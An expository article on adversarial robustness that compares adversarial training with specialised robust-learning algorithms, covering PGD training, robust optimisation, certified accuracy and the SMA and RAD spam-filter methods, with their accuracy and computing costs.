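# Adversarial training and specialised robust-learning algorithms on large datasets: accuracy and computing cost

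## Robust learning and where its computing cost comes from

Robust learning is machine learning for classifiers whose inputs someone may alter on purpose. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, after training on examples that people have labelled. Ordinary training relies on later inputs resembling the labelled ones, but an attacker can gain by making them differ. The two broad defences are to train an ordinary learning method on altered examples and to use a method whose equations account for the attacker. Both usually take more computing than ordinary training, but for different reasons, and the extra computing grows with different factors.

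### Evasion attacks and threat models

A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. "Prize" and "free" have positive weights, while "meeting" and "attached" have negative ones. A spammer whose message totals 1.5 can swap "prize" for a milder word, or add a few lines about a meeting, until the total drops below zero, without changing what the message advertises. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the inputs a trained model receives in use but not the model itself. This differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. The altered message is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed within stated limits so that the model gets it wrong.

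Those limits are part of the threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. NIST separates white-box attackers, who know the whole system including its training data, from black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and read the answers, with a range of grey-box cases in between. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

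For images, the attacker's changes are usually limited by distance from the original. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the set of all images *z* with *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ ε, where *x* is the original image and ε is the largest distance allowed. One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞.

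Emails have no equally natural measure of distance. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, penalise changes instead. Their attacker looks for the version *x′* that minimises *f*(*x′*) + *c*(*x′*, *x*), where *f* is the filter's score and *c* is the penalty for moving away from the original message *x*. If the best version still fails to get through, the attacker sends the original. The attacker rewrites heavily when the penalty is small and changes nothing when it is large enough.

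### Adversarial risk and the min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ so as to minimise a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors on the training data. Li and colleagues bring in the attacker through an attack oracle, written O(θ, *x*), which is any procedure that takes a model and an input and returns the attacker's altered input. It can be an optimisation program. It can also be a statistical model of how people behave, and in one experiment they used such a model, fitted to the edits that human volunteers had made to spam. The training loss after the attacker has responded to the current model is the adversarial risk:

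$$
\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{legitimate}} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)\;+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{spam}} \ell\big(\theta,\ \mathcal{O}(\theta, x_i),\ y_i\big)
$$

Here *y* is the correct label and ℓ is the loss on one example. Li and colleagues also add a term that keeps the weights small. Only the spam passes through the oracle, since senders of legitimate mail have no reason to disguise it. The problem is that θ appears twice in the right-hand sum, so a small change in the weights can make the spammer switch from one rewording to another, and the loss then jumps.

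If the attacker has no editing costs and simply wants to raise the loss as far as the limits allow, the oracle becomes a maximisation and training becomes a min-max problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most work on neural networks now follows:

$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]
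$$

S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, and 𝔼 is the average over the data. Solving the inner maximisation means attacking a given model, and solving the outer minimisation means training a model that withstands the attack.

Nobody has an efficient exact solution to the inner problem for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps to raise the loss. It starts from a random point inside the permitted set. At each step, it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find whether a higher or lower value of each pixel would raise the loss. It then shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction and clips any pixel whose perturbation exceeds the limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten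 steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, a perturbation that no small change makes more damaging, even though a more damaging one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist. The case for training against PGD relies heavily on this experimental finding.

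### Two strategies and a disputed boundary

Adversarial training alternates between an attack oracle, which makes adversarial examples against the current model, and an ordinary learner, which trains on them as it would on any other data. A specialised robust-learning algorithm changes the learner's objective or solver to handle the attacker. For example, it may rewrite the min-max problem as one large minimisation, or minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

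Researchers draw the line between adversarial training and specialised robust-learning algorithms in different places. Mądry and colleagues present PGD training as robust optimisation, the field of mathematics that seeks solutions that work for every permitted value of uncertain data. Yet they describe the update step as replacing each input with its adversarial version and "normally training the network on the perturbed input".

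In *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) show how to solve a robust problem approximately using only a solver for the ordinary one. Their simpler algorithm repeatedly moves the uncertain data a gradient step towards worse values and calls the ordinary solver on the result, then averages the solutions. This is close to PGD training, except for the averaging and the full solve in each round. The dimension of the problem does not directly affect how many solver calls are needed, but halving the tolerated error quadruples the number.

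The useful test for computing cost is whether a method can reuse an existing training routine unchanged. PGD training and the scheme of Ben-Tal and colleagues both can, regardless of what they are called. Some methods are harder to classify, such as the TRADES loss, which Bartoldson and colleagues use to balance accuracy on clean and attacked images. It keeps the same optimiser but changes the objective.

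### Where specialised algorithms spend their computing

The classical specialised approach is to write down the robust counterpart, a single optimisation problem whose constraints or objective cover every permitted perturbation. If the attacker has only a few options, this means repeating each training example's constraint for every possible attack, so 100,000 emails with 50 possible rewordings each give five million constraints. A linear problem stays linear, as Goerigk and Schöbel (2015) note in their survey *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, and the usual solver still works if all the constraints fit in memory.

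These lists are rarely short, because when *d* features can each move between a lower and an upper value, the permitted set is a box with 2^*d* corners. With 30 features, that is more than a billion corners for every example. Many corners are redundant, because satisfying one constraint automatically satisfies others, and Goerigk and Schöbel report drastic speed-ups from leaving those out. Without such a shortcut, exact robust methods can solve only small discrete problems. Goerigk and Schöbel's rough table of the sizes these methods could handle ranges from spanning trees on about 100 nodes to knapsack problems with about 5,000 items, while the ordinary versions of such problems can easily be solved at sizes in the millions. These figures are a decade old and come from planning problems, but Li and colleagues describe the same kind of limit in learning, where an exact method for spam filters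 could handle no more than 10 to 30 features.

Duality, a standard technique for replacing an inner maximisation by an equivalent formula, can shrink an infinite family of constraints to one. Suppose a solution *x* must satisfy *a*·*x* ≤ *b*, and the vector *a* may lie anywhere within distance ρ of a known value *â*. The worst *a* is the one that leans furthest in the direction of *x*, which adds ρ‖*x*‖ to the left-hand side. The whole family reduces to

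$$
\hat a\cdot x+\rho\,\lVert x\rVert_2\le b .
$$

There is now a single constraint, but it is no longer linear, so the problem is a conic quadratic program and a linear-programming solver cannot handle it. With such ball-shaped or ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, the robust version of a conic quadratic program is a semidefinite program, for which Ben-Tal and colleagues say solvers are significantly slower. The robust version of a semidefinite program is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Ben-Tal and colleagues also cite two robust versions of support vector machines, linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest gap, that need a conic solver in place of the standard one. However, they also report that some standard methods, including support vector machines with a penalty on the size of the weights, are already equivalent to a robust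 problem, so the protection requires no extra computation.

Deep networks have no such simple formula. Methods that aim to prove robustness compute bounds on the values each unit in a layer can take over all permitted inputs, then use them to bound the next layer, and so on to the output. The simplest version tracks a lower and an upper bound for each unit, so a forward pass takes roughly twice the usual computation. Tighter bounds need more complex calculations, and the training routine has to store the intermediate results and differentiate through them.

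Certifying a finished model input by input requires further computation after training. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and it must repeat this for every prediction that is to carry its guarantee. Adversarial training adds no such step, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the finished model takes the same amount of computation to run as an ordinary one.

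### Constraint generation and its relation to retraining

One can often avoid writing out the full robust counterpart. Constraint generation, also called a cutting-plane method, starts with a few constraints and adds others only when they prove necessary. *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the procedure in this form:

1. Solve the problem for one setting of the uncertain data, normally the expected one.
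2. Hold that solution fixed and search the permitted set for the setting that violates the constraint most.
3. If there is a violation, add the constraint for that setting and return to solving.
4. If there is none, stop, because the solution now holds for the whole set.

The advantage of this approach is that the problem keeps its type. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that, in the linear case, each addition is one more linear constraint that removes solutions which would fail in the newly found scenario, so the ordinary solver still works. However, every round requires solving the problem again and searching again for the worst case, and Ben-Tal and colleagues warn that the running time of one such method can be exponential in the dimension. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025) reports that either this approach or full reformulation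 can perform better in tests, depending on the type of problem and the solver.

Iterative retraining has the same loop. The developer trains a model fully, uses the attack oracle to find inputs that get past it, adds those to the data, and trains again until the oracle finds nothing new. Li and colleagues turned this into a general procedure called RAD that can wrap any learner. The two methods are close but not equivalent. A constraint forbids a violation outright, while an added example only contributes to the loss, and the learner may still get it wrong. Old additions also stay in the data, so a spam message for which the oracle has found five rewordings counts six times in the retraining loss, whereas the adversarial risk counts only the attacker's current choice. An earlier paper suggested that its own generation method was equivalent to retraining, but Li and colleagues reject this.

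Neural network researchers mostly use another form of adversarial training, which works batch by batch. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the common algorithm in their survey *Adversarial Training*. For each small batch of examples, the program picks starting perturbations, runs the attack with the weights frozen, computes the loss on the perturbed examples and updates the weights once. It does not add the adversarial examples to the dataset or use a "nothing new" test to decide when to stop, and for most of the run it attacks a model that is only partly trained.

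### The cost of attacking every batch

Let T be the computation required for one ordinary training pass on a batch, which runs forward to compute the loss and backward to compute its gradients. Each PGD step also requires a full forward and backward pass, as *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) explains. An attack of M steps therefore requires MT, and the weight update requires another T, so each batch requires (M + 1)T in total.

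ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images. A conventional run goes through them 90 times, which makes about 115 million image passes. Adversarial training with M = 7 attack steps needs eight times as many, about 922 million, and seven eighths of them are used to compute the attacks.

Iterative retraining, by contrast, uses most of its computation for training. Suppose a developer ran ten rounds on the same photographs, trained from scratch for 90 epochs (full sweeps through the data) in each round, and found a new adversarial example for every photograph every time. The tenth round would train on ten times the original number of images. Over all ten rounds, training would take about 6.3 billion passes and the seven-step attacks only 90 million. Real runs should need fewer passes, since the oracle will not find a new example for every image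 in every round, but the calculation helps explain why the method suits learners that train quickly and why people with large networks prefer to attack each batch.

The (M + 1)T rule is approximate. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the final update and counts M times the computation of ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues put an iteration of ten-step training at about nine times the computation of an ordinary iteration, rather than the eleven times given by the rule, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the weights.

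Clock time departs further from the rule. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that seven-step training took roughly seven times as long as standard training on two graphics processors, but only about twice as long on eight. The rule also assumes a fixed number of epochs. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that adversarial training could take close to 100 times as long as ordinary training to converge, with most of that time spent generating attacks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that the seven-step CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues took four days to train on a single graphics card. The rule gives 2T for single-step attacks (M = 1), which explains why researchers have long tried to make them good enough for training.

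### Many examples, many features, many parameters

People who call a learning problem large may mean any of three things, and the two strategies respond to them differently.

The computation needed for batch-by-batch adversarial training grows in proportion to the number of examples. The number of constraints in a robust counterpart also grows in proportion, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster.

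Adding features increases computation most for exact methods, because the possible combinations of changes multiply. It has little effect on PGD, since one backward pass gives the direction in which to change every pixel, and the number of features affects PGD's computation only through T.

More parameters raise T directly, and robust networks tend to need more of them. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images alone. Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size and data size separately on CIFAR-10, from 6 million to 316 million parameters and from 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. With one of their better image generators, the best model size grew as the 0.56 power of the computing budget and the best dataset size as the 0.43 power. With ten times the computation, the best model would be about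 3.6 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest generator the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so most of any extra computation was best used on a larger model. Their strongest network trained on 300 million distinct images and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, although each image was only 32 by 32 pixels, or about 3,000 input features.

### Empirical and certified accuracy

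Comparisons of computing requirements mean little unless the methods' robustness is measured in a comparable way. The literature uses two measures. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attacks that were tried. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly with a guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. This guarantee is a proof, except in randomised smoothing, where it holds with a stated high probability. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, because attacks can miss perturbations that work and a proof method can be too crude to certify some inputs that are in fact robust.

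A weak attack can make the empirical figure badly misleading. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the risk measured with any given attack as a surrogate for the true adversarial risk. Training can lower the surrogate while the true risk stays high. Gradient-free attacks in the paper cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect" and attributes much of this to the difficulty of evaluation.

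Croce and Hein show how PGD itself can fail. A network ranks the classes by numerical scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change its decisions, but it pushes the network's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, they found that almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate.

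Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The others are FAB, a white-box attack of a different design, and Square Attack, which only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack became the standard test, and by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.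 The two PGD variants alone can take 1,000 forward and backward passes on an image when the attacks fail, so Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws with a 40-step PGD attack instead and accepted figures about 1% too high.

Testing with a strong attack can understate a network's robustness if the threat model allows changes so large that an image no longer fits its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. By that estimate, a score near 90% would match human performance.

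Comparing certified with empirical accuracy puts certified defences at a disadvantage, because certified accuracy is guaranteed while a better attack might still reduce empirical accuracy. Croce and Hein made this comparison in 2020 when they judged provable defences not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations. If one model has 60% certified accuracy and another has 65% empirical accuracy, those figures alone do not show which is more robust.

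## Spam filters: exact game-theoretic training against retraining

Spam filters allow an unusually direct comparison of the two strategies, because the same researchers developed one of each and ran both on the same emails. Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik first built SMA, a specialised algorithm that aims to minimise the adversarial risk exactly. SMA followed a decade of work that treated spam filtering as a game between a filter's developer and a spammer. Li and Vorobeychik then worked with Xinyun Chen on RAD, the iterative retraining procedure.

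### Earlier games and their restrictions

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes one of the earliest of these games. The developer chooses a filter, the spammer chooses how to edit each message, and each side has its own gains and losses. Ideally, the developer would find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues considered finding one generally intractable, because the number of possible filters is doubly exponential in the number of features. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 different messages, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail.

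Dalvi and colleagues therefore concentrated on a game with one move for each side. The spammer, who does not expect the developer to anticipate any edits, finds the lowest-cost set of edits that gets each message past an ordinary filter. The developer then builds the best filter against those edits. Even the spammer's move is NP-hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it by rounding the word weights to multiples of a fixed step and solving the problem one word at a time. For a message 1.5 points over the threshold, with steps of 0.01 and 1,000 yes-or-no features, this takes at most roughly 300,000 operations. The method works only for naive Bayes filters, which add up separate evidence from each word, and it requires both sides to know each other's costs. It also stops after one exchange, so a spammer who studies the new filter may still get past it.

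Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the spammer respond to the final filter. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before responding. With the developer as leader, this gives a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. To evaluate any filter, the developer must first work out the spammer's best response to it. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every formula in them is linear, so Brückner and Scheffer restricted the spammer until the inner problem had a simple solution. Their spammer can give the features any real values, pays a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved, and has a smooth convex loss. The best response to a filter with weights θ is then

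$$
x' = x+\tau\,\theta ,
$$

where τ is one number per message, and is negative if the spammer wants a lower score. One unknown and one equation per email replace the whole inner problem. Standard solvers for smooth problems can handle the result, though they may stop at a local optimum. If the spammer's loss is linear and every email matters equally, τ is the same for all of them, and the game reduces to a support vector machine that demands a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

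Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails, with up to 582,100 word features. However, they trained each filter on only 400 emails and tested it on later ones. In 80 comparisons, the version with a logistic loss for the spammer did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine 69 times and significantly worse 6 times. It had little advantage on a collection that covered only a few months, which they attributed to the spam having hardly changed. When they increased the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200 on another collection, the game-based filters lost much of their lead in accuracy, and the difference in running time widened.

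The real-valued features are a poor fit for spam. A message either contains the word "prize" or does not, but the formula may give the spammer's altered message a value of 0.3 for that word. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that few robust methods could handle binary features, although spam and malware filters commonly use them.

### SMA, the exact method

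The Stackelberg game multi-adversary model (SMA), the main proposal of Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), applies to linear filters with yes-or-no features. It treats each spam message in the training data as the ideal message of a separate spammer. In the 2014 version, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost edit that gets past the filter, and sends the original if that edit exceeds a fixed budget. The 2018 version can also handle a spammer who weighs a lower score against the cost of editing.

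SMA turns the bilevel problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which every formula is linear but some variables can only be 0 or 1. Given a list of possible attack messages, let T<sub>a</sub> be the features of message *a*. For every attack *a* and spammer *i*, the program has a binary variable z<sub>ai</sub> that equals 1 if spammer *i* sends attack *a*. Exactly one of these variables equals 1 for each spammer, and further constraints ensure that it corresponds to that spammer's best attack on the list.

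If that attack is within the budget, the filter's score for spammer *i*'s message is the sum of z<sub>ai</sub>(θ·T<sub>a</sub>) over all the attacks. The program has to find both z and θ, so this formula multiplies unknowns, which is not allowed in a linear program. SMA therefore introduces an auxiliary variable m<sub>aij</sub> to stand for the product of z<sub>ai</sub> and the weight θ<sub>j</sub> of feature *j*. With a constant *M* larger than any weight, it requires

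$$
-Mz_{ai}\le m_{aij}\le Mz_{ai},
$$
$$
\theta_j-M(1-z_{ai})\le m_{aij}\le\theta_j+M(1-z_{ai}).
$$

If z is 0, the top line forces *m* to be 0, and if z is 1, the bottom line forces *m* to equal θ<sub>j</sub>. Either way, *m* equals the product, and the program remains linear.

This program would still be far too large if it included every spam message and every possible attack. Li and Vorobeychik group the spam into 100 clusters and treat the average message of each cluster as one spammer. They limit the number of attacks by constraint generation, which starts with a few random attacks and adds the best one found for each cluster in every round until the list stops growing.

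If the list has reached 500 attacks and there are 100 clusters, the program has 50,000 pairs of an attack and a spammer, with one binary variable for each. Each pair also needs an auxiliary variable for every feature, which makes 1.5 million auxiliary variables at 30 features and 100 million at 2,000. Each auxiliary variable adds four inequalities, so the program has about 6 million inequalities at 30 features and 400 million at 2,000.

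The binary variables make the program harder to solve than its size suggests. A typical solver first lets them take fractional values, then fixes them at 0 or 1 one after another, and the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially. The fractional solutions help little here, because when z is 0.5 the inequalities let *m* lie almost anywhere between −*M*/2 and *M*/2. SMA must also solve a new, larger program in every round.

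Only the program is exact, because the clusters replace real messages with averages and the search for new attacks is often approximate. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik described the result as "locally optimal", although the 2018 abstract calls it optimal. Clustering seems to do little harm, since they found that 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best error rate and took much less time than larger numbers of clusters.

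### RAD, the retraining method

RAD, short for retraining with adversarial examples, has no program of its own to solve. It needs a learner and an attack oracle, and works as follows:

1. Give each spam message in the training data an empty list.
2. Train the learner on the original data and everything on the lists.
3. Run the attack oracle on each original spam message against the new filter.
4. Add the altered message to that message's list, unless it is already there.
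5. If any list has grown, return to step 2. Otherwise, keep the current filter.

SMA has a similar loop, but its training step is much harder because its program lets the spammers switch between the attacks on the list as the weights change. RAD treats every stored attack as another spam example to classify correctly, so an ordinary learner can do the training.

Li and colleagues use an attack oracle called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, changes it to best improve the spammer's objective, and repeats until the improvements become negligible. For yes-or-no features, it tries both values and keeps the better one. For continuous features, it takes a small gradient step. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, where no single change helps but a combination would, so it can restart from several random points and keep the best result.

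Each round requires one training run and one attack per spam message, so the total computation is that amount multiplied by the number of rounds. Li and colleagues report that the procedure takes 5 to 20 rounds when it stops by itself. It must stop eventually if the features can take only finitely many values, but it may not stop if they are continuous, so the developer may have to limit the number of rounds.

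Each training run also takes longer as the lists grow. In their 2014 experiments, Li and Vorobeychik trained on 3,172 Enron emails, half of them spam. If RAD found a new version of every spam message in every round, the tenth training run would use 17,446 emails. If training time is proportional to the number of emails, all ten runs together would take about 32 times as long as ordinary training, and the oracle would make 15,860 attacks. A developer can reduce this work by clustering the spam, as in SMA. Li and colleagues say that with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every few examples, it is enough to take steps on the newly added messages.

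Coordinate greedy requires less computation for linear filters than for neural networks. In a linear filter, changing one word changes the score by that word's weight, so each trial takes almost no computation. In a neural network, each trial requires a new forward pass, so trying every word once with 2,000 features takes at least 2,000 passes. PGD avoids this because each step needs only one backward pass.

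### What the bound guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that RAD's training loss is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk that any filter of the same type could achieve. Let N<sub>i</sub> be the list for spam message *i*, and let θ̂ be the final filter. Its training loss is

$$
L_N(\hat\theta)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{legitimate}}\ell(\hat\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{spam}}\ \sum_{x'\in N_i\cup\{x_i\}}\ell(\hat\theta,x',y_i)+\text{weight penalty}.
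$$

When RAD stops, the spammer's best response to θ̂ is already on the list for each message. The inner sum therefore includes the loss on that response, together with the losses on the other versions. Losses are never negative, so leaving out the other versions can only reduce the total. What remains is L<sub>A</sub>(θ̂), the adversarial risk of the final filter, which cannot be lower than the best achievable:

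$$
L_N(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ L_A(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ \min_\theta L_A(\theta).
$$

This argument fails if the developer stops RAD early, because some best responses may then be missing from the lists. It also requires an oracle that always finds the best response. RAD *minimises* an upper bound only if, in addition, the final training run reaches the lowest possible training loss. That is realistic for logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which have convex losses, but it is not assured for neural networks. For a network, the inequality still holds for the final model if the other conditions are met, but other weights might have given a smaller upper bound.

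The bound can also be loose, because every stored variant adds to the training loss. A message with five variants and a loss of 0.2 on each version, including the original, adds 1.2 to the training loss but only 0.2 to the adversarial risk. If the filter can classify every version with almost no loss, both are close to zero and the bound is tight. The bound is least informative when spam and legitimate mail overlap, because some loss is then unavoidable.

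Averaging the six losses would stop spam from dominating the data, but it removes the guarantee. If the loss is 1.2 on the spammer's current choice and zero on the other five versions, the average is 0.2, while the true adversarial risk is 1.2. Replacing old examples with new ones has a similar effect, because the spammer can return to a version that the training data no longer contains. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that batch-by-batch adversarial training therefore loses the guarantee, especially if the adversarial examples replace the originals.

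In practice, the oracle is rarely exact, since finding the best edit is NP-hard for yes-or-no features even with a linear filter. A weak oracle can also make RAD stop too soon, because it finds nothing new while successful attacks still exist. Li and colleagues allow for this with a second bound, on the number of classification errors. Let p<sub>L</sub> be the probability that coordinate greedy with *L* restarts misses the best response, and let *B* be the number of spam messages. With probability at least 1 − *p*, the lowest achievable number of errors under attack is no more than the training loss plus

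$$
\delta(p)=Bp_L+\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\log^2 p-8Bp_L\log p}-\log p\Big).
$$

With 1,000 spam messages, a 1% chance of missing the best response and *p* = 0.05, the extra term is about 19 errors. In their experiments, p<sub>L</sub> fell towards zero after relatively few restarts. They acknowledge that this could take exponentially long in general, so the result depends on the filters and data they tested.

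### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues compared SMA and RAD on Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features. The simulated spammer's penalty for editing a message grew exponentially with the distance from the original, at a rate set by a parameter λ, so a small λ put little penalty on extensive rewriting. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that gets blocked.

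RAD's F1 score was nearly as high as SMA's, particularly when editing carried a non-trivial penalty, and RAD ran much faster. An ordinary support vector machine was much easier to evade than either. Li and colleagues show both comparisons in graphs and do not state the speed-up as a number.

They then ran RAD without SMA on larger problems, with 2,000 word-frequency features for Enron and 784 pixels for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They retrained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers. The ordinary versions, especially the linear ones, often failed when edits carried a small penalty. The retrained versions kept very high accuracy, almost regardless of λ.

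On unaltered data, RAD was never significantly less accurate than ordinary training and was sometimes more accurate, even though the stored variants give spam more weight in the training data.

These larger tests are weaker evidence for RAD's accuracy than they appear. There was no exact solution to compare with, so only the 30-feature problem supports the claim that RAD nearly matches the optimum. The simulated spammers also used the same kind of attack that RAD had trained against, so the results measure empirical robust accuracy under a familiar attack. A better search might have found messages that got past the filter.

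Li and colleagues tested what happens when the developer misjudges the spammer's costs. They trained RAD for exponential costs and attacked it with a spammer whose costs were quadratic, then with one who could substitute equivalent words at no cost. RAD remained effective in both cases. They also tested it on ten spam and phishing emails that human volunteers had rewritten. Retraining against the model of the volunteers' edits made the filter catch more of these emails. The volunteers were much less successful than the automated attacks, which suggests that people who edit by hand are less dangerous than tests with those attacks would indicate.

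The papers differ on how many features SMA can handle. Li and colleagues give a limit of 10 to 30 in their introduction but 15 to 30 in their conclusion, and Li and Vorobeychik refer to "dozens" in 2018. All are far below the thousands that RAD can handle.

SMA's slowness limits it to filters with few features, which are also easier to evade. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik trained ordinary filters on the 5 to 1,000 most informative Enron features and found that the filters needed more features under attack than in ordinary tests. When a filter uses few features, a spammer can more easily find a synonym or misspelling that it ignores, such as "claerance" for "clearance". SMA also used more features when the spammer could make more attempts.

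The experiments show RAD's advantage in handling many features, but they do not test it on millions of examples. The largest collection in the 2018 paper, the full Enron archive, has about 500,000 emails, and the 2014 training set was much smaller. Running ten rounds on a million spam messages would require ten million attacks and could add almost as many training examples. That may be manageable for a linear filter.

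### Specialised methods that scale

SMA is slow because it combines yes-or-no features with a separate spammer for each message or cluster. Other specialised algorithms avoid the problem by making different assumptions. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021), the developer can choose any filter, including one that blocks messages with chosen probabilities. Attackers belong to a small number of types. An attacker of type *i* gains U<sub>i</sub>(*v*) if a message with features *v* gets through and loses D<sub>i</sub>(*v*) if the filter catches it. The developer loses whatever the attacker gains, and also incurs a loss from false alarms.

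If the filter blocks *v* with probability π(*v*), the attacker's expected gain is (1 − π)U<sub>i</sub> − πD<sub>i</sub>. To keep this at or below some limit G<sub>i</sub>, the developer needs a π of at least (U<sub>i</sub> − G<sub>i</sub>)/(U<sub>i</sub> + D<sub>i</sub>). A higher probability would only cause more false alarms, so the best choice is

$$
\pi(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i\frac{U_i(v)-G_i}{U_i(v)+D_i(v)}\Big\}.
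$$

The developer therefore has to choose only one number, G<sub>i</sub>, for each type of attacker, however many features the messages have. Roussillon and Loiseau find these numbers with a linear program that minimises the average loss on a sample. The program's size depends on the number of examples and attacker types but not on the number of possible messages. The probability that the answer is exactly optimal approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows, although the rate can be very slow for some problems.

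Their main example used 284,807 credit card transactions, and training took less than 15 minutes. A fraudster gained the transaction amount if successful and lost nothing if caught, so the formula becomes π = 1 − G/amount for any amount above G. When the penalty for false alarms was low, the filter blocked about 90% of €700 transactions, which implies a G of about €70. When the penalty was about 12 times as high, it blocked about 10%, which implies a G of about €630.

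This shows that an equilibrium method can handle many examples, but the test used only one of the dataset's features, the amount. Roussillon and Loiseau tested the effect of adding features on artificial data. They also replaced the real frauds with simulated attackers, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy against actual fraudsters. To apply the method to spam, the developer would need to know how much each possible message is worth to each type of spammer. If every spam message represented a separate type, as in SMA, 1,586 spam and 1,586 legitimate messages would produce about 2.5 million constraints. The problem would still be a linear program, without SMA's binary variables, but it would lose much of the reduction in computation that comes from having few types.

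Researchers have also found faster ways to solve Brückner and Scheffer's game for linear models when both sides use squared-error losses. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) rewrites the game as a semidefinite or conic program, the same types of problem that make some robust counterparts slow. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) replaces these with a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere. The running time of this method grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data, divided by the square root of the permitted error.

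That is a large saving for text, because most words are absent from most messages. Brückner and Scheffer's largest collection had 169,612 emails and 541,713 features, so a full table would have about 92 billion entries. If each email contained 200 different words, only about 34 million of those entries would be nonzero. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) reports a further substantial reduction in running time on large, sparse datasets, with solutions of competitive quality. Its algorithm does most of the heavy matrix computation once, at the start, and then repeats simple updates.

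These solvers still work only with squared-error losses and linear models, and still use the real-valued edits that SMA was meant to avoid. The reported speed-ups are over other solvers for the same game, so they don't show whether these solvers would be faster or more accurate than RAD on the same emails.

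## Linear models: robust reformulation against added adversarial examples

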